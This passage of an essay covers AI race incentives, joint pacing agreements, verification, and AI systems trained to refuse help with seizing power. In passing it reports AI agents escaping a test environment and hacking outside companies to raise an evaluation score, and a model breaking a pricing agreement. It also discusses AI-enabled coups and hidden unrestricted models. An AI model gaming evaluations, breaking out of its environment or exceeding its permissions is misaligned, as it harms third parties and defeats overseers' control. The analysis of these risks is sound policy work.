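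Such rules would reduce the reward for arriving first, and so the reason to rush. Forethought thinks a clause about travel beyond the solar system might get into a new law or treaty without much resistance, because governments regard rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely in the next few decades. But the United States currently takes a very permissive view of private resource extraction in space, and a country that expects to get there first has a reason to keep the rules permissive.

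In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue against such restrictions. They point out that early advantages often don't last. Rockefeller and Carnegie captured enormous positions in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell resources to people who can use them better, and an owner who hoards gives others a reason to invent substitutes. Salib and Goldstein also warn that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, while dividing resources among everyone slows deals and lets single owners hold out. They favour clear, medium-sized property rights, even if the first to arrive gets them.

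This argument is strong for owners who want profit, but an owner who wants to stay the richest may refuse to sell at any price that would let the buyer catch up. Standard Oil is also an awkward example, because the American government broke it up. The government could do that because it was much stronger than the company, which might not be true of a company that controlled a thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Medium-sized property rights would reduce this danger, but somebody would have to stop the first arrival from claiming hundreds of them.

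### More ways to be first

If a town ranks people on twenty scales instead of one, up to twenty people can come first. In Freiman's example, Ann and Ben each rank first by their own weighting of music and money, which shows how having more scales can satisfy people who want status. Governments and professions can easily add scales by creating prizes and titles, but they can't make people care about them. There is little evidence that adding scales would help. The closest is a finding by Bursztyn and colleagues that people who had just written about a proud moment were less keen on luxury clothing.

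Anthropic's Dario Amodei has tried to get AI companies to also compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible because researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them.

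However, companies that compete on safety still compete on capabilities. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that wants to be admired for safety therefore still has a reason to lead in capabilities.

Separate scales can satisfy people who want respect, but power is harder to divide this way. Nearly two hundred people can be heads of government at the same time, so in one sense the world already has many first places. A president can still lose a country because a neighbour's army has grown, and adding more scales doesn't prevent that. People who want power over others therefore also need protection from one another. Goldstein and Salib imagine a distant future in which many planets govern themselves under a few shared rules. That would give many people a place to lead, if somebody could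 stop the strongest planet from invading the others.

### Agreements to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

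In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Joint restraint is attractive because it doesn't have to change who is ahead. Suppose developer A releases each new model three months before developer B. If both wait 75 days between generations, after six generations each is up to 450 days later than it would have been, but A is still three months ahead and both have had more time to test their models. If A alone waits even 14 days each time, it could lose 84 days of its roughly 90-day lead over six generations. The actual losses would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

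Amodei proposed a rule of this kind at the end of November. He outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block the training or release of models. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

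On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen wrote at the start of December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks this could help a bill, though the White House may resist it.

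Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait of its own, during which its new models will not work on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. If he is right about the danger, even the longer wait is useful mainly for what people do with the time.

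### Why verification matters

An agreement lasts only if each side expects to catch the other cheating. Take the two rivals for whom consumption is worth −1/*c*, and let *g* be what each gains from a truce compared with an open contest. A rival who cheats without being caught also gains an extra 0.5 by winning for certain. If the other side notices in time, both return to the contest and the cheat gains nothing. With a probability *d* of detection, keeping the agreement is better when

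*g* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*g* + 0.5).

| Wealth of each rival | Gain from the truce, *g* | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 99% |

The richest rivals need almost perfect inspections, but a danger that threatens both sides makes an agreement easier to keep. If racing, even in secret, brings a 1% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as losing, the benefit of keeping the agreement rises by 0.1, and the richest rivals need only a 79% chance of detection. AI developers who believe that a race could end in disaster for everyone are therefore much more likely to keep an agreement than rivals who only want to save money.

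Forethought points out that inspectors looking for cheating could count chips and power stations, but would find it much harder to see improvements in software. It thinks spying would make it difficult for the United States or China to hide an acceleration from the other for long. Each side could then respond to what the other did, which makes cooperation easier than if they faced the dilemma only once. Evaluators inside AI companies could see more than inspectors who count chips and power stations. Amodei says Anthropic has started working with some evaluators, and he wants them to have the same sort of access as employees.

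A September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. The institutions for this hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating companies like itself. OpenAI described how federal rules would override other laws in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors.

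### Who gains from a slower race

Joint restraint keeps everyone in their place, which makes it attractive to a leader but gives others a reason to distrust it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the costs are fixed, and that big companies can absorb them while firms making many small custom models can't. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the company in front should decide how fast everyone goes.

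These are reasonable suspicions. A company with a rank goal would welcome a law that froze the order while it was first. But Altman and Elon Musk also supported the first version of Amodei's proposal, and neither of them would gain from keeping Anthropic ahead. Their support is less reassuring to a start-up, since a freeze could protect all the large companies from newcomers. A law could exempt models below a certain capability level, which would answer much of Sacks's complaint about cost. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A rule could also let companies below the frontier catch up but make any company wait before moving it forward. That would do less to protect the leader, though leaders might like it less.

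A private agreement to slow down also raises an antitrust problem because it resembles a cartel. The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Under such an agreement, the companies sell a slightly worse product than competition would force them to offer, and each can gain by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it undercut its partners' drink prices by a cent. Unlike fixing drink prices, which gives customers nothing, a slower race may also benefit the public if it prevents a disaster.

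Legislation avoids much of this difficulty, because companies can obey a law without making a deal with one another. It also binds companies that would refuse a voluntary agreement. But an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. A Chinese government that wants to be first may reasonably see this as a request to stay behind permanently.

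### AI systems that refuse to help seize power

Developers could also train their models not to help anyone take power illegitimately. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to refuse such requests, even from Anthropic. It compares Claude to the many soldiers, officials and others whose cooperation a power grab has usually required. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by asking whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to elections or courts, and is acting openly. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, OpenAI said it would not allow people to use them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This promise is broader than Anthropic's instruction to Claude but less specific.

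Refusal of this kind goes beyond obedience. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. In one example, a man builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network. He learns that it is also making politics more polarised, and changes nothing. The system is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but it isn't socially aligned. A system that helps its principal stage a coup would also be directly aligned.

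If AI systems' refusals to help with a coup worked, they would weaken contests for power. The winner of the AI race could no longer take everything, so winning would be worth less, and rivals who feared such a takeover would have less reason to strike first. But rivals would have to believe that the refusals were real, and a promise in a public document can't prove this. The refusals also wouldn't stop a principal from becoming far richer than everybody else by legal means.

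The hardest problem is that the developer writes the rules and trains the model. A company whose leaders wanted power could train a private version without the restriction while the public version went on refusing. Forethought therefore recommends information security strong enough to limit what even senior executives can do with a model. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies could look for unrestricted copies, provided the company couldn't dismiss them or choose what they saw. Korinek and Balwit conclude that governments must enforce norms on developers and operators, because a company's own interests won't always lead it to social alignment.

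Governments can also direct AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, roughly as the Senate has over senior appointments. The proposal is meant to guard against AI systems weakening the restraint that soldiers and civil servants now place on an American president. The president can't dismiss members of Congress, but their review would offer little protection if the president's party controlled Congress and did not object.

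### The liberal reply

Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the long-term future underestimate markets and democracy, which already limit contests between powerful people. Karl Marx expected capital to accumulate in fewer and fewer hands until the system collapsed. Instead, wages rose, voters demanded welfare states, and governments taxed the rich and broke up monopolies.

Part of the argument is that leaders need supporters to stay in office, and the number they need affects how they spend. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend and needs ten supporters. Giving each of them 100 is a cheap way to keep their loyalty. A leader with the same budget who needs 10,000 supporters could give each only 0.1, so would do better to fund a public service worth 1 to everyone. Democracy makes leaders depend on many supporters, so it pushes even selfish leaders towards spending that benefits most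 people.

Democracy also makes promises to share more believable. Goldstein and Salib explain that before ordinary people had the vote, the rich might offer to pay higher taxes when they feared a revolution, but everyone could see that they might stop when the danger passed. Once ordinary people can vote, they can keep the taxes in place, and their vote is hard to take away. This addresses the main weakness of the Windfall Clause. Goldstein and Salib argue that if a single company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily decide to tax it heavily, regulate it or take it over.

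Voters could decide that, but whether anyone could carry out the decision depends on who controls the police, the army and the computers they use. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes how a leader could gain control of all three with the cooperation of very few people. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI systems may have goals of their own, so leaders would have to bargain with them as they now do with people, and that new technology may give citizens more powerful ways to threaten the state. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because developers are trying to build AI systems that do what their principals want, and a world in which ordinary citizens have very destructive weapons would be dangerous for other reasons.

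Goldstein and Salib give a better answer to fears of permanent domination. One influential account of how AI could make a society's values permanent assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They note that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all make it harder to create one. But a coup needs superiority within only one country, which many leaders have had.

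Trade also helps less in a contest over rank than the paper suggests. Some writers worry that people who each want as many resources as possible will have nothing to exchange once everything has an owner. The paper argues that such people can still specialise and share inventions, so that all of them get more. This works for someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible, but if two people each want the larger share of the universe, making the universe more productive doesn't help either of them get it.

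If every AI system had a vote, people could compete for control of a democracy by buying computing power, because whoever bought the most could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that only do what a particular person wants, and perhaps capping the total share of votes that other AI systems can have. They accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes to cope with AI. Voters and legislators would have to make those changes while they can still enforce them, because a company or leader who had already escaped their control would have no reason to agree.
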